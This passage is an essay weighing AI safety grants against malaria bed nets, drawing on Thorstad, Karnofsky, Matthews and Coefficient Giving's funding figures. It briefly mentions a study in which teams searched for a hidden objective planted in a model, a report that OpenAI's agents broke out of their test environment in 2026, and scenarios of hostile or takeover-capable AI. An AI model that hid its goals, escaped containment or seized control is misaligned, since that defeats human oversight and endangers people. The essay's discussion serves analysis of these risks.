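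The result does remove the huge margin for error. With 10²⁴ people at stake, the estimate of what the money achieves could be wrong by a factor of a billion without changing the answer, whereas on Thorstad's model an error of a factor of 40 would change it. For someone who expects a 20% risk in every century, surviving this one is worth about 50 billion lives, only six times the number of people alive today. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that correcting three common mistakes in these calculations lowers the value further, perhaps enough to threaten the case for the work.

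### A dangerous period that ends

Longtermists can answer that the risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that any civilisation that discovers powerful technology passes through a "time of perils", and either destroys itself or learns to live safely. Thorstad calculates how this would change the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk. The table gives that value as a number of centuries like our own, assuming a risk of 20% per century while the danger lasts.

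| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterward is extremely low. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity almost certainly won't reach safety whatever a donor does now.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting existential risk to fall sharply. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united. But India and China each contain over 15% of the world's people, so a world government would have less than seven times as many citizens to protect as either country's government does now, and Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by far more than a factor of seven. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks this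 century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A hostile AI that had conquered Earth would probably attack a colony on Mars too.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made an economic argument in 2020 that societies should spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but points out that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who fear extinction blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend their money optimally, but countries have an incentive to leave safety to one another.

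He sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, because it raises too many questions for one paper. For AI risk work, this is the most important possibility. A controlled superintelligence might detect engineered viruses early, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a rival, perhaps within decades. If so, getting AI right would secure much more than one century. But this assumes a lot, and a system strong enough to suppress every later threat would also be strong enough to enforce the permanent dictatorship that Greaves and MacAskill describe.

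The argument doesn't require confidence that the risk will fall, since expected value also counts outcomes that are merely possible. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. If the risk stayed at even 0.01% a century, humanity would have practically no chance of lasting that long. Anyone who gives humanity a 1% chance of surviving a billion years therefore gives at least a 1% chance to the risk falling almost to nothing.

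Suppose a reader is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and gives a 1% chance to its falling to one in ten million after two centuries. For her, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 1,600 centuries, nearly all of it from the outcome she thinks unlikely. Thorstad can fairly ask where the 1% comes from, because nobody has observed a civilisation become safe. But nobody knows enough about the next few centuries to rule that outcome out either. If she put the chance at one in a trillion, it would add almost nothing unless she also imagined a much larger future, as Matthews's wizard would.

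## How much weight an estimate without trials deserves

Any calculation that favours AI risk work needs a figure for how much a grant lowers the risk, and so far all such figures are guesses. Using their own guess, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that AI risk work is thousands of times as cost-effective as bed nets, even if humanity never leaves Earth. Many donors feel that a guess shouldn't so easily outweigh evidence from 23 randomised trials of bed nets. Whether they are right depends on how much weight an estimate deserves when nobody can check it.

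### Feedback

Jeff Kaufman, an early member of the movement, argued for global poverty work at Effective Altruism Global in 2015. His main point was that people succeed when they can find out whether what they are doing works (Kaufman 2015, *Why Global Poverty?*). Someone who buys a bad product can complain to the shop, but if he buys it for a stranger overseas, the stranger may not even know that something was supposed to arrive. Donors can get round this lack of feedback by running experiments, involving the people they want to help, or giving them cash.

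Kaufman couldn't see how to do anything similar for AI. Much of the research in 2015 was mathematical. Researchers tried to work out what properties a safe AI would need, then which theorems would help to build one. They might prove those theorems and win mathematicians' respect, but if they had chosen the wrong ones, he said, "there's no way for us to find out". He contrasted AI with asteroids, which scientists understand well enough that governments already pay to track them. He thought some other risk might be both neglected and measurable, but he knew of no good candidate.

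Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy's global health programme, made a fuller case in 2021. He did not dispute the moral claim that future people matter. He liked global health because a funder can save many lives, learn along the way, and later see that the work made a difference. Early campaigns to get hens out of cages, for instance, succeeded, and funding for them then grew more than tenfold. Feedback also helps funders decide when to stop. If the American prison population had been growing after five years of grants for criminal justice reform, Berger would have questioned the programme.

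He suspected that these advantages compound, though he didn't claim that any one of them was worth a factor of ten. If the people running a programme learn enough to do 10% more good per dollar each year, they do 2.6 times as much good per dollar after ten years. That is a strong reason to choose nets if the two estimates are close, but not if the estimate for AI is a thousand times higher.

Kaufman's description fits the AI safety research of 2015 better than today's. Many researchers now work on existing models and can see whether a fix changes how a model behaves. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. Berger welcomed practical work of this kind. But the researchers had planted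 the objective themselves, and one that arose by accident in a far more capable system might be much harder to find. Unlike Kaufman's mathematicians, the teams learned whether their tools worked on the model they were studying, but not whether their work made anyone safer.

### Karnofsky's prior

GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by Holden Karnofsky, gives the general argument against trusting rough estimates. Karnofsky was answering people who estimated a charity's value with a formula full of guesses and acted on the result. They defended this by saying the guesses were as likely to be too low as too high. Some thought charities working to prevent extinction must be the best, since any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

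Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you make a wild guess that $1,000 given to medical research would save two lives. If you act on the raw numbers, you let the child drown. Karnofsky also worried that if donors reward high estimates, however shaky, charities have an incentive to announce ambitious goals and publish nothing about their results.

His alternative was to start from a *prior*, what you would expect of an option before seeing its estimate, and to adjust it only as far as the estimate's reliability justifies. BeerAdvocate does this by adding ten imaginary average reviews, at 3.66 stars each, to every beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70 and ranks higher, as most drinkers would expect.

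Charities have no review counts, so Karnofsky used the spread of possible values instead. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. When the variances are equal, the adjusted value is halfway between the two. When the estimate's standard deviation is ten times the prior's, the prior gets a hundred times the estimate's weight.

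A larger claimed benefit can count for less than a smaller one. With a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of *X* with a standard error of *X*, the adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1). This is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. Matthews's wizard, who asks for $10 to prevent extinction, therefore weakens his case by claiming a larger benefit.

Toby Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with much of this. He accepted that someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next, and said Giving What We Can had been informally discounting weakly supported estimates since before its launch. But he thought Karnofsky had shown only that people should calculate expected value properly, not that they should stop maximising it. He also denied that the bell curve was the right distribution for the mugger. Amodei thought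 the objection went further than Ord allowed. He wrote that expected value might be the right goal, but that explicit calculations are so hard to get right that rules of thumb and intuition often do better.

When GiveWell published a follow-up, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Carl Shulman found an odd consequence of using a bell-curve prior for how much good charities do per dollar. If humanity could have a long and prosperous future, then some ways of averting catastrophe must do an enormous amount of good per dollar. The prior makes it practically impossible for any charity to do that much good, so it implies that humanity has no such future. We can't learn that from how charities usually perform, so something must be wrong with the prior. Shulman accepted that the problem is less severe, but still there, if the prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

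### The adjustment on a logarithmic scale

Charities differ by multiples, so a logarithmic scale is natural. The steps from 1 to 10 and from 10 to 100 are equally long on this scale, and each is called an *order of magnitude*. The illustrative calculation below uses figures GiveWell published for nets, but the prior and the figures for AI are invented.

If a donor expects a typical programme to be about as good as GiveWell's benchmark (1x), with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, then 95% of programmes fall between about 0.01x and 100x. David Barry, one of Karnofsky's readers, attributed a spread this wide to GiveWell when he modelled charities that treat a parasitic disease.

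GiveWell's estimate for the Congo grant is 16x, and its published quartiles imply an error of about 0.43 orders of magnitude. A hypothetical estimate for AI risk work might be 1,000x with an error of two orders of magnitude, so it would be no surprise if it were wrong by a factor of 100. With this prior, the weight on an estimate is 1/(1 + error²), where the error is in orders of magnitude.

- For nets, the weight is 1/(1 + 0.43²), or 0.84. The logarithm of 16 is 1.20, and 0.84 × 1.20 is about 1.02, which corresponds to about 10x.
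- For AI, the weight is 1/(1 + 2²), or 0.2. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, and 0.2 × 3 is 0.6, which corresponds to about 4x.

The estimate for AI began about 60 times higher than the one for nets and ended up less than half as high, at 4x compared with 10x. These figures are medians, so the true value is as likely to be above them as below, but expected value depends on the mean. If the uncertainty is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the mean is higher than the median because the best outcomes are so much larger than the rest. The mean equals the median multiplied by 10 to the power of 1.15 times the remaining variance, which is 0.16 for nets and 0.8 for AI. This gives means of about 16x for nets and 33x for AI, so AI has the higher expected value.

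If these figures were right, AI risk work would have only about a one in three chance of doing more good than nets. But it would have a 6% chance of doing more than 100 times as much good, and those outcomes would account for more than two thirds of its expected value. A donor who maximises expected value should therefore fund AI risk work, and one who wants to be fairly confident of choosing the better option should fund nets. This is the dispute about fanaticism again, but a 6% chance is much harder to dismiss than one in a trillion.

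The answer also depends on how widely programmes vary. The table repeats the calculation with a prior half as wide.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Nets, median | Nets, mean | AI, median | AI, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order of magnitude | 10x | 16x | 4x | 33x |
| Half an order | 5x | 7x | 1.5x | 3x |

With the narrower prior, nets are better on both measures. But that prior is hard to reconcile with what we know of health programmes. The best treatments in 80,000 Hours' data were 60 times as good as the median. If the standard deviation were half an order of magnitude, only about one treatment in 5,000 would be that good.

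However, some of the variation in such data is error. In its 2011 follow-up, GiveWell reported serious faults in a well-known set of figures on what aid achieves per dollar. Nobody has data on how much programmes to prevent unprecedented disasters vary in effectiveness. A donor could defend using either row of the table, and the choice between them reverses the result.

Shrinking the estimate for nets at all may also be wrong. People who compare many options and pick the one with the highest estimate tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, a problem called the optimizer's curse. GiveWell says in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it already mostly corrects for this by adjusting important inputs sceptically before it calculates anything. Cutting the estimate from 16x to 10x then applies the same scepticism twice. An AI researcher who has already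 lowered her own estimate could object to a further cut for the same reason.

Karnofsky never claimed his argument ruled out AI, and he went on to lead the Open Philanthropy Project as it began funding AI safety. He put more trust in conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of evidence, because their errors partly cancel. For AI, this evidence might include forecasts, experiments on existing models and the history of other dangerous technologies. A donor who thinks these sources agree could reasonably assume an error smaller than two orders of magnitude.

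### What Matthews took back

Another way to judge an estimate is by the track record of the people behind it. In 2026 Dylan Matthews wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he had underrated them, and that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" he had been wrong in 2015 to dismiss a technology that didn't yet exist. He had assumed that if AI mattered so much, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be reacting to it. He had also distrusted any argument that required several leaps of imagination.

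Some of the people Matthews met at that conference went on to do work he now calls "incredibly impactful". Chris Olah more or less founded the study of what happens inside AI models and co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell shaped the personality of Claude, Anthropic's AI system. Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research.

Matthews retracted only part of his earlier view. He wrote that his mistake was dismissing the possibility that AI would transform the world, not disagreeing with anyone's exact assessment of the danger. He still finds long-range speculation generally unreliable. He also didn't revisit his 2015 argument that counting a vast number of future lives lets a minuscule probability justify almost anything, and developments in AI since then don't bear on it. Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety research. He discloses this, but it makes his change of mind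 weaker evidence than if he had no such tie.

The record looks different for three claims: that AI would advance quickly, that it is dangerous, and that the work of people worried about AI has made it less dangerous.

They were right that AI would advance quickly, at a time when most computer scientists did not expect it to. Matthews also cites more recent forecasts. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews estimated that the actual figure was on course to reach $650–700 billion. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two researchers from the same community, forecast most of 2025 accurately but underestimated how much AI companies would earn, which was their main error. These results are impressive, but Matthews chose the examples knowing how they had turned out. A fair test would also include the community's failed forecasts.

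The evidence that AI is dangerous is more mixed. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, but nothing close to an existential catastrophe has happened. Someone could have foreseen every advance since 2015 and still be wrong about whether people can keep control of the resulting AI systems. The people Matthews praises also disagree with one another about the danger.

There is hardly any direct evidence that AI safety work has reduced the danger. Supporters can show that the field has grown and that they helped it grow. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% named a specific recruitment or training project among the most important influences on their career path. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a member of the Coefficient Giving team behind such surveys concludes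 that past efforts had large and predictable effects on people who now work on AI safety. But Coefficient Giving funds the kind of projects it was asking about, and recruiting people is only an intermediate result, as shipping bed nets to a port is for a malaria charity. AI companies would also have paid for some of the safety research anyway.

A rough calculation shows how much a good forecasting record should raise the AI estimate. Suppose the estimate's error of two orders of magnitude comes equally from doubt about the size of the danger and doubt about what the money achieves, at about 1.4 orders each. (The squares of independent errors add, and 1.4² + 1.4² is about 2².) If the record halves the first error, the adjusted median rises from 4x to 7x, still below the 10x for nets. Halving the second error too would raise the median to about 32x. Accurate predictions about AI progress can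 justify more trust in the community's view of the danger, but they are weak evidence of what a grant achieves.

### Did the worriers make things worse?

The people who worried earliest about AI also helped to create the companies that build it. Alton's *The end is nigh* recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Sam Altman has said Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI staff who worried about safety founded Anthropic. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes a LessWrong discussion in which Oliver Habryka, who helps run that forum, says effective altruists and their allies played a substantial role in founding all three companies. He would feel better about a world without these companies, though he says he is quite uncertain. Tyler Cowen, the economist who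 posted the quotation, thought this influence deserved congratulation.

The charge also extends to research. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, answered Matthews by pointing to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped to invent it as a safety technique, and it turned awkward text predictors into products that millions of people wanted to use. A small group from the same circles also worked out how predictably language models improve with size, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer for a single model while many colleagues were sceptical. Salon's *AI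 doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) makes a similar accusation from outside the movement.

Defenders reply that most of this would have happened anyway. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Another participant answered that ChatGPT caused a stir because the public hadn't realised what language models could already do. The participant argued that people would have found out eventually, perhaps when the next model came out, so the $10 billion wasn't a counterfactual effect.

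That is a fair reply about 2022, when large companies already had similar models, but it works less well for the early years. In a Bloomberg interview quoted by Fortune (2025), Altman said that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start a company to build artificial general intelligence (AI on a par with human abilities). When so few people are interested in an idea, each can make more difference to when it arrives. henryaj admits that nobody knows what would have happened without them.

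Defenders also reply that if critics blame early concern about AI for OpenAI, they should also credit it for a field of researchers who had thought about the danger for years before governments asked about it. Without either, AI might have arrived a few years later, but hardly anyone would have been ready to study it, so the extra years would have been worth less. But this reply assumes that the delay would have been short, and defenders have no better evidence for that than critics have for a long delay.

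Past harm matters to a donor deciding today only as a guide to future harm. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so a safety grant is very unlikely to speed up its development as much as a few enthusiasts could in 2014. The risk also depends on the grant, since training people for jobs at the leading AI companies is more likely to speed up AI than paying independent researchers to test those companies' models.

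Even so, the history shows that competent, well-meaning people can do harm when they mean to do good, and the calculation left this out. It used a logarithmic scale, which cannot represent negative numbers, so every programme counted as doing at least some good. Ord mentioned this as a flaw in such models. If the AI work worth 33x on average had more than about a 26% chance of doing equal harm instead, its expected value would fall below the 16x for nets. A donor who finds the critics at all persuasive might well put the chance that high for some kinds of AI work.

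### Cluelessness

A donor may have no idea whether the long-run effects of an action are good or bad, which philosophers call *cluelessness*. Critics often raise this problem against AI risk work, but it also applies to bed nets.

Berger gives an example from Shulman in which you saved a neighbour's life 10,000 years ago. The neighbour's work and descendants might have moved history forward by a millionth of a year. Because the population has been growing, perhaps a hundred more people would be alive today as a result. That indirect effect is larger than the one life you saved, and you could not have foreseen it.

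Children who survive because of the Congo grant will also work, have families and affect their country in ways no one can trace. One of them might become a tyrant, but another might just as easily prevent a war. These possibilities give a donor no more reason to expect harm than benefit, so she can reasonably treat them as cancelling out. The effects of economic growth are harder to set aside, because there are real arguments on both sides. Growth may make countries more stable and better able to handle a crisis, or it may bring dangerous technology sooner than people can learn to manage it. If a donor believes that 10¹⁴ people may live in future, even a minute effect on the chance of extinction could outweigh the 67,000 deaths that GiveWell expects the grant to avert, and she can't say whether the grant would raise or lower that chance.

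A longtermist may answer that this favours work aimed directly at extinction, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if the cheapest way to save children from malaria were also the best way to protect humanity. Preventing extinction would also have a lasting benefit, provided the future is worth having. But the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows that a donor can be unsure whether a particular AI grant makes extinction more or less likely. Berger complained that longtermists' proposals tended to be either bland or hard to defend as reliably good. Researchers have some chance of reducing the doubt about AI because it concerns the next few decades, but nobody will ever be able to trace a bed net's effects on the year 3000.

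Cluelessness made Berger more modest and more sympathetic to people who refuse to stake everything on one theory, but he didn't think it was a reason to give up on doing good. A donor who counts only people alive today avoids most of the problem, since she can ignore anything that happens after they die. She still has to ask whether an AI grant might backfire within their lifetimes, and she has much less reason to ask that about a bed net. A donor who also counts future generations can't dismiss AI risk work as too uncertain while treating the long-run effects of nets as zero, unless she has some reason to think those effects cancel out.

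## How donors divide money between the two

In 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety and another $1 billion to the programmes GiveWell recommends. A donor with billions can do more good by funding both causes, even if one initially does more good per dollar. As it funds that cause, it uses up the best opportunities there, and at some point its next dollar does more good elsewhere. A donor with $5,000 gives too little to have this effect, so if she wants to maximise expected value, she should give everything to the cause she thinks better.

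### Why a large funder splits its money

A simple model of diminishing returns is *logarithmic returns*, in which each doubling of a budget adds the same amount of good. Going from $100 million to $200 million then achieves as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. The value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent.

Suppose a funder has a budget *B* and spends *x* of it on AI risk and the rest on nets. Let *a* and *b* stand for what the next dollar would achieve in AI and in nets if both had the same budget. Up to a constant, the total good is

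*a* ln *x* + *b* ln(*B* − *x*).

The total good is greatest when the next dollar does the same amount of good in both causes, so that *a*/*x* = *b*/(*B* − *x*), which gives *x* = *aB*/(*a* + *b*). If AI is four times as good as nets (*a* = 4*b*), it gets four fifths of the money, or $800 million out of $1 billion. Its budget is then four times as large, which cancels its fourfold advantage on the next dollar.

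A donor with $5,000 can ignore diminishing returns, because adding her money to the $800 million lowers the value of the next dollar by less than one part in 100,000. If she agrees with the funder that AI is four times as good, the next dollar does equal good in both causes, and she can give to either. If she thinks AI is ten times as good, the next dollar does two and a half times as much good there by her estimate, so she should give all $5,000 to AI.

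The formula applies to the total each cause receives from all donors. If a funder has $1 billion, and other donors already spend $400 million on nets and nothing on AI, the total is $1.4 billion. The ideal AI budget is 80% of that, or $1.12 billion, so the funder should give the full $1 billion to AI. Nets also get little when AI is estimated to be far better. If it is a thousand times as good, nets get about $1 million of the $1 billion.

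### Karnofsky's case for several worldviews

Holden Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explains why Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which he ran at the time, funded such different causes. It defines a *worldview* as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. These may be beliefs about facts, morality, or how far to trust rough calculations. *Worldview diversification* means putting substantial money behind each worldview the funder finds plausible, though not necessarily equal amounts.

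He began with the case against dividing the money. On his figures, GiveWell's top charity saved a year of life for about $100, while campaigns against battery farming freed over 200 hens from cages for each dollar. The campaigns did about 10,000 times as much good if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, and none if it doesn't matter at all. Only a narrow range of values in between would make the two about equal, so one is probably far better. A foundation also has less reason to hedge than an investor, who can be ruined by a failed investment, because a failed grant can't bankrupt it. That seems to favour giving everything to whichever option looks best.

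His first answer relies on diminishing returns. He guessed that in causes such as AI risk, giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one is five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview, it does 5 in the best one. Putting everything into the best one does 10 units of good, while an even split does 14. If his guess holds at every scale, the ideal split gives the best worldview about 53% of the money and does nearly 16 units.

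If the best worldview were more than nine times as good as the others, giving it everything would beat the even split. Karnofsky accepted that diminishing returns can't justify diversification when one worldview is orders of magnitude better. But he thought the plausible worldviews were roughly comparable, partly because intelligent people knew the arguments for each one and still rejected it. A longtermist who thinks AI risk work is thousands of times as good as bed nets will say that Karnofsky assumed the worldviews were comparable when he needed to show it.

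He also imagined ten people with different values, none of whom knows which of them will inherit a fortune. If the heir spends it all on her favourite cause, that cause gets 2 units of good and the others get none. If she divides it evenly, each cause gets 1. Before they know who will inherit, an agreement to share would raise the expected good for each person's cause from 0.2 units (a one in ten chance of 2) to a guaranteed 1, so they would all agree. The real donors already know they have the money and never made such an agreement, so the argument persuades only people who think a fair hypothetical bargain should bind them.

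Diversifying has practical benefits too. A funder with staff in several fields can change direction quickly when its beliefs change. It can also judge its own record better, because a foundation that made only long-shot bets might go decades without learning whether it was choosing well. Karnofsky did not recommend diversifying to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

### The 2018 plan and the current statement

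In 2018 Open Philanthropy proposed dividing its money into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. It expected to give at least 50% to buckets aimed at the long-term future, and about 10% to "straightforward charity", which for the time being meant GiveWell's recommendations. It planned to give at least $50 million a year each to policy and scientific research, and had not decided the share for farm animals. The donors behind Good Ventures had the final say.

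Donors could instead give each worldview a probability and compare everything on one scale, but the answer can depend on the unit they use. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a person and a 50% chance that it counts for nothing. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a person on average, so helping 300,000 chickens does more good than helping 1,000 people. Measured in chicken lives, a person is worth 100 chickens on the first view and infinitely many on the second. The average is therefore infinite, so helping one person does more good than helping any number of chickens.

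*Worldview Diversification*, the current statement from the funder Coefficient Giving, lists four worldviews, which focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and animals. Its main argument is that there may be no neutral scale on which to compare them, whereas Karnofsky had started from expected value. Coefficient Giving therefore generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall. It has no precise formula, and it accepts that the result won't be the best possible by any single standard. It still thinks smaller donors can sensibly choose one area.

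The lack of a common scale is a better reason for funding both chicken welfare and charities that help people than for funding both malaria nets and AI safety. A donor who counts only people alive today can measure both nets and AI safety in lives saved, though she is unsure how many lives each grant would save. Her reasons for splitting a large budget are that uncertainty and diminishing returns.

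### Fixed shares and missed trades

A fixed annual budget for each cause can leave both worse off than they need to be. Suppose a funder gives bed nets and AI safety $100 million each every year. In the first year, another $10 million for nets would save 3,000 children, while the last $10 million of the AI budget trains 20 researchers. In the second year, the last $10 million for nets saves only 1,500 children, while another $10 million for AI would train 40 researchers. Moving $10 million from AI to nets in the first year, and the same amount from nets to AI in the second, would save 1,500 more children and train 20 more researchers over the two years.

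If the funder moves $10 million from AI to nets in the first year and moves the same amount back in the second, it saves 1,500 more children and trains 20 more researchers, and neither cause loses money over the two years. A funder that refuses this swap also acts as though its values had changed, because it treats a researcher as worth at least 150 children in the first year and at most 37 or 38 in the second.

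Allowing trades would fix this example, and the 2018 plan already suggested possible deals between worldviews. But the manager of the AI budget might grow more alarmed every year and keep borrowing from global health, promising to repay when the danger passes. The funder set up separate budgets partly to protect global health in case the alarm is mistaken. To borrow safely, the AI manager would have to say in advance what evidence would make her less worried, which is hard to do well.

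Some critics would prefer the funder to estimate what progress in one cause is worth in terms of the other, then adjust the budgets until the last dollar does as much good in each. That would remove the inconsistency, but the split would then depend on an estimate of how far AI grants reduce the risk, and nobody has a reliable one. Separate budgets waste some money but limit the damage from a bad estimate.

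### Does any worldview favour nets?

The philosopher Richard Chappell likes worldview diversification but argues in *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking* that the usual list of worldviews does not justify funding global health. Donors who care about the far future have reason to fund work on existential risk, while those who care about the near term and count animals have reason to help chickens or shrimp, because a dollar helps so many of them. Global health comes first only for donors who care about the near term and give animals no weight, a position Chappell finds hard to defend.

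He would replace the list with three aims: reducing suffering, reliably increasing what humanity is capable of, and backing work that is unlikely to succeed but would do a very large amount of good if it did. Global health serves the second aim, because a child who survives malaria may grow up to work, raise a family and help others, while work on AI risk serves the third. The choice between them then depends mainly on how far to trust explicit estimates of expected value. He thinks it is more reasonable to be unsure about that than about whether animals matter.

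Several readers doubted that Chappell's new foundation would support the same charities, since a funder who aims to increase human capacity might prefer to help people already better placed to contribute than people in extreme poverty, or might pay families to have more children. Chappell replied that lives are so much cheaper to save in poor countries that this probably outweighs differences in what people go on to contribute, and that he knew of no proven, cheap way to raise fertility. Another reader said most people fund global health because they value human lives for their own sake. Chappell saw no principled reason to separate the value of saving a life from the wellbeing a longer life contains.

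His account also makes the case for bed nets depend on their least certain effects. GiveWell can estimate how many children will survive, but donors may be clueless about whether faster economic growth makes humanity safer. The simplest defence of nets is still that they keep children alive at a known cost. A donor who is unsure how much a chicken's suffering matters, or how much an AI grant achieves, can reasonably give a large share of her money to nets for that reason.

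### The 2026 increases

Coefficient Giving's commitments to both causes grew very quickly in 2026.

| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations | about $100 million | about $100 million | $1 billion |

The AI and biosecurity figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026. The AI row covers technical research, security and building up the field. The GiveWell figures for 2024 and 2025 are averages from a three-year commitment of $300 million. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes. The 2026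 figures in the three rows add up to more than that, perhaps because they count promises and Smith's figure counts payments.

Coefficient Giving originally planned to give GiveWell's recommendations a much smaller share of its 2026 funding. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), published in December, put the share at a little over 10%, close to the figure in the 2018 plan. Seven months later, Coefficient Giving announced a "one-off surge" in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). It also lowered its funding bar for global health and wellbeing from 2,000x to 1,000x, which means a health grant must save a year of healthy life for every $100 instead of every $50.

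GiveWell's allocation rose nearly sixfold, partly because of how the value of its grants changes as spending grows. With logarithmic returns, halving the bar would only double the budget. Coefficient Giving thinks the value of GiveWell's grants falls more slowly than that of its own, because charities can expand net or vaccine delivery more easily than a funder can expand advocacy or research. As a budget grows, a larger share of it goes to causes whose returns fall more slowly. In 2025 AI safety received about three and a half times as much as GiveWell's recommendations, and in 2026 the two are roughly level.

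GiveWell reported in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that it made $418 million of grants in 2025 and expected to make about $1 billion or more in 2026. If returns were logarithmic and nothing else changed, that growth would lower its cost-effectiveness bar from 8 times its benchmark to about 3.3 times. GiveWell had lowered the bar only to 6 times, which it expected to add around $90 million of grants. But other things did change. Its research staff had doubled in two years, so it could find more good programmes, and cuts to foreign aid had opened new funding gaps. GiveWell may also lower the bar again.

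Coefficient Giving had to convert between its own units and GiveWell's to decide how much to give GiveWell. In 2025, researchers from each organisation assessed a sample of the other's grants. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving rated its own about three times as highly as GiveWell did. Coefficient Giving took a middle value and now treats its 1,000x as about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell's funding bar is higher, at 6 times the benchmark, which is a reason to move money to GiveWell until the two bars are equal.

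The organisation's leaders disagree about what the grants are for. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, thinks GiveWell's well-tested programmes add a little worldview diversification to a portfolio of riskier grants. Otis Reid, who leads global health and wellbeing, thinks comparing the two bars already covers everything that matters. The bars apply only to global health and wellbeing, so meeting them doesn't show that a dollar spent on bed nets does as much good as one spent on AI safety.

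### Wealth from AI companies

Coefficient Giving spent faster on global health mainly because it expected much more money later, from Good Ventures and new donors. That money depends on what it calls "extremely volatile assets". It does not name them, but much of the expected wealth is in AI companies. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion in May, and that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

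Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by the two companies would create about $370 billion of philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if donors gave away a tenth of that each year, it would come to about $40 billion, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the assets at perhaps $400 billion, but warns that the range of possible outcomes is much wider than a single figure suggests.

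The amount that reaches global health could be small. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes it as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share donors give away soon, and the share of those gifts that goes to global health. If donors give away 10% of $370 billion a year and 5% of that goes to global health, that is $1.85 billion a year. Changes that aren't extreme could cut this by nine tenths. If the assets are worth half as much, donors give away 5%, and 2% of that goes to global health, the total is $185 million a year.

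If the larger sums do arrive, spending more now makes sense. Suppose global health charities will have $1 billion this year and $3 billion next year. If returns are logarithmic and the opportunities are the same in both years, the next dollar does three times as much good this year as it would next year. A funder that can bring $1 billion forward should do so, leaving $2 billion for each year. Charities also need time to hire staff and plan, so donations today can help them use later donations well.

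Charities may expand in anticipation of donations that never arrive. Coefficient Giving says this is quite possible, though it thinks donations are just as likely to far exceed its expectations as to be low or zero. AI safety groups face the same uncertainty. The Next Web pointed out that funding for independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations, which also creates a conflict of interest.

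### What AI timelines mean for nets

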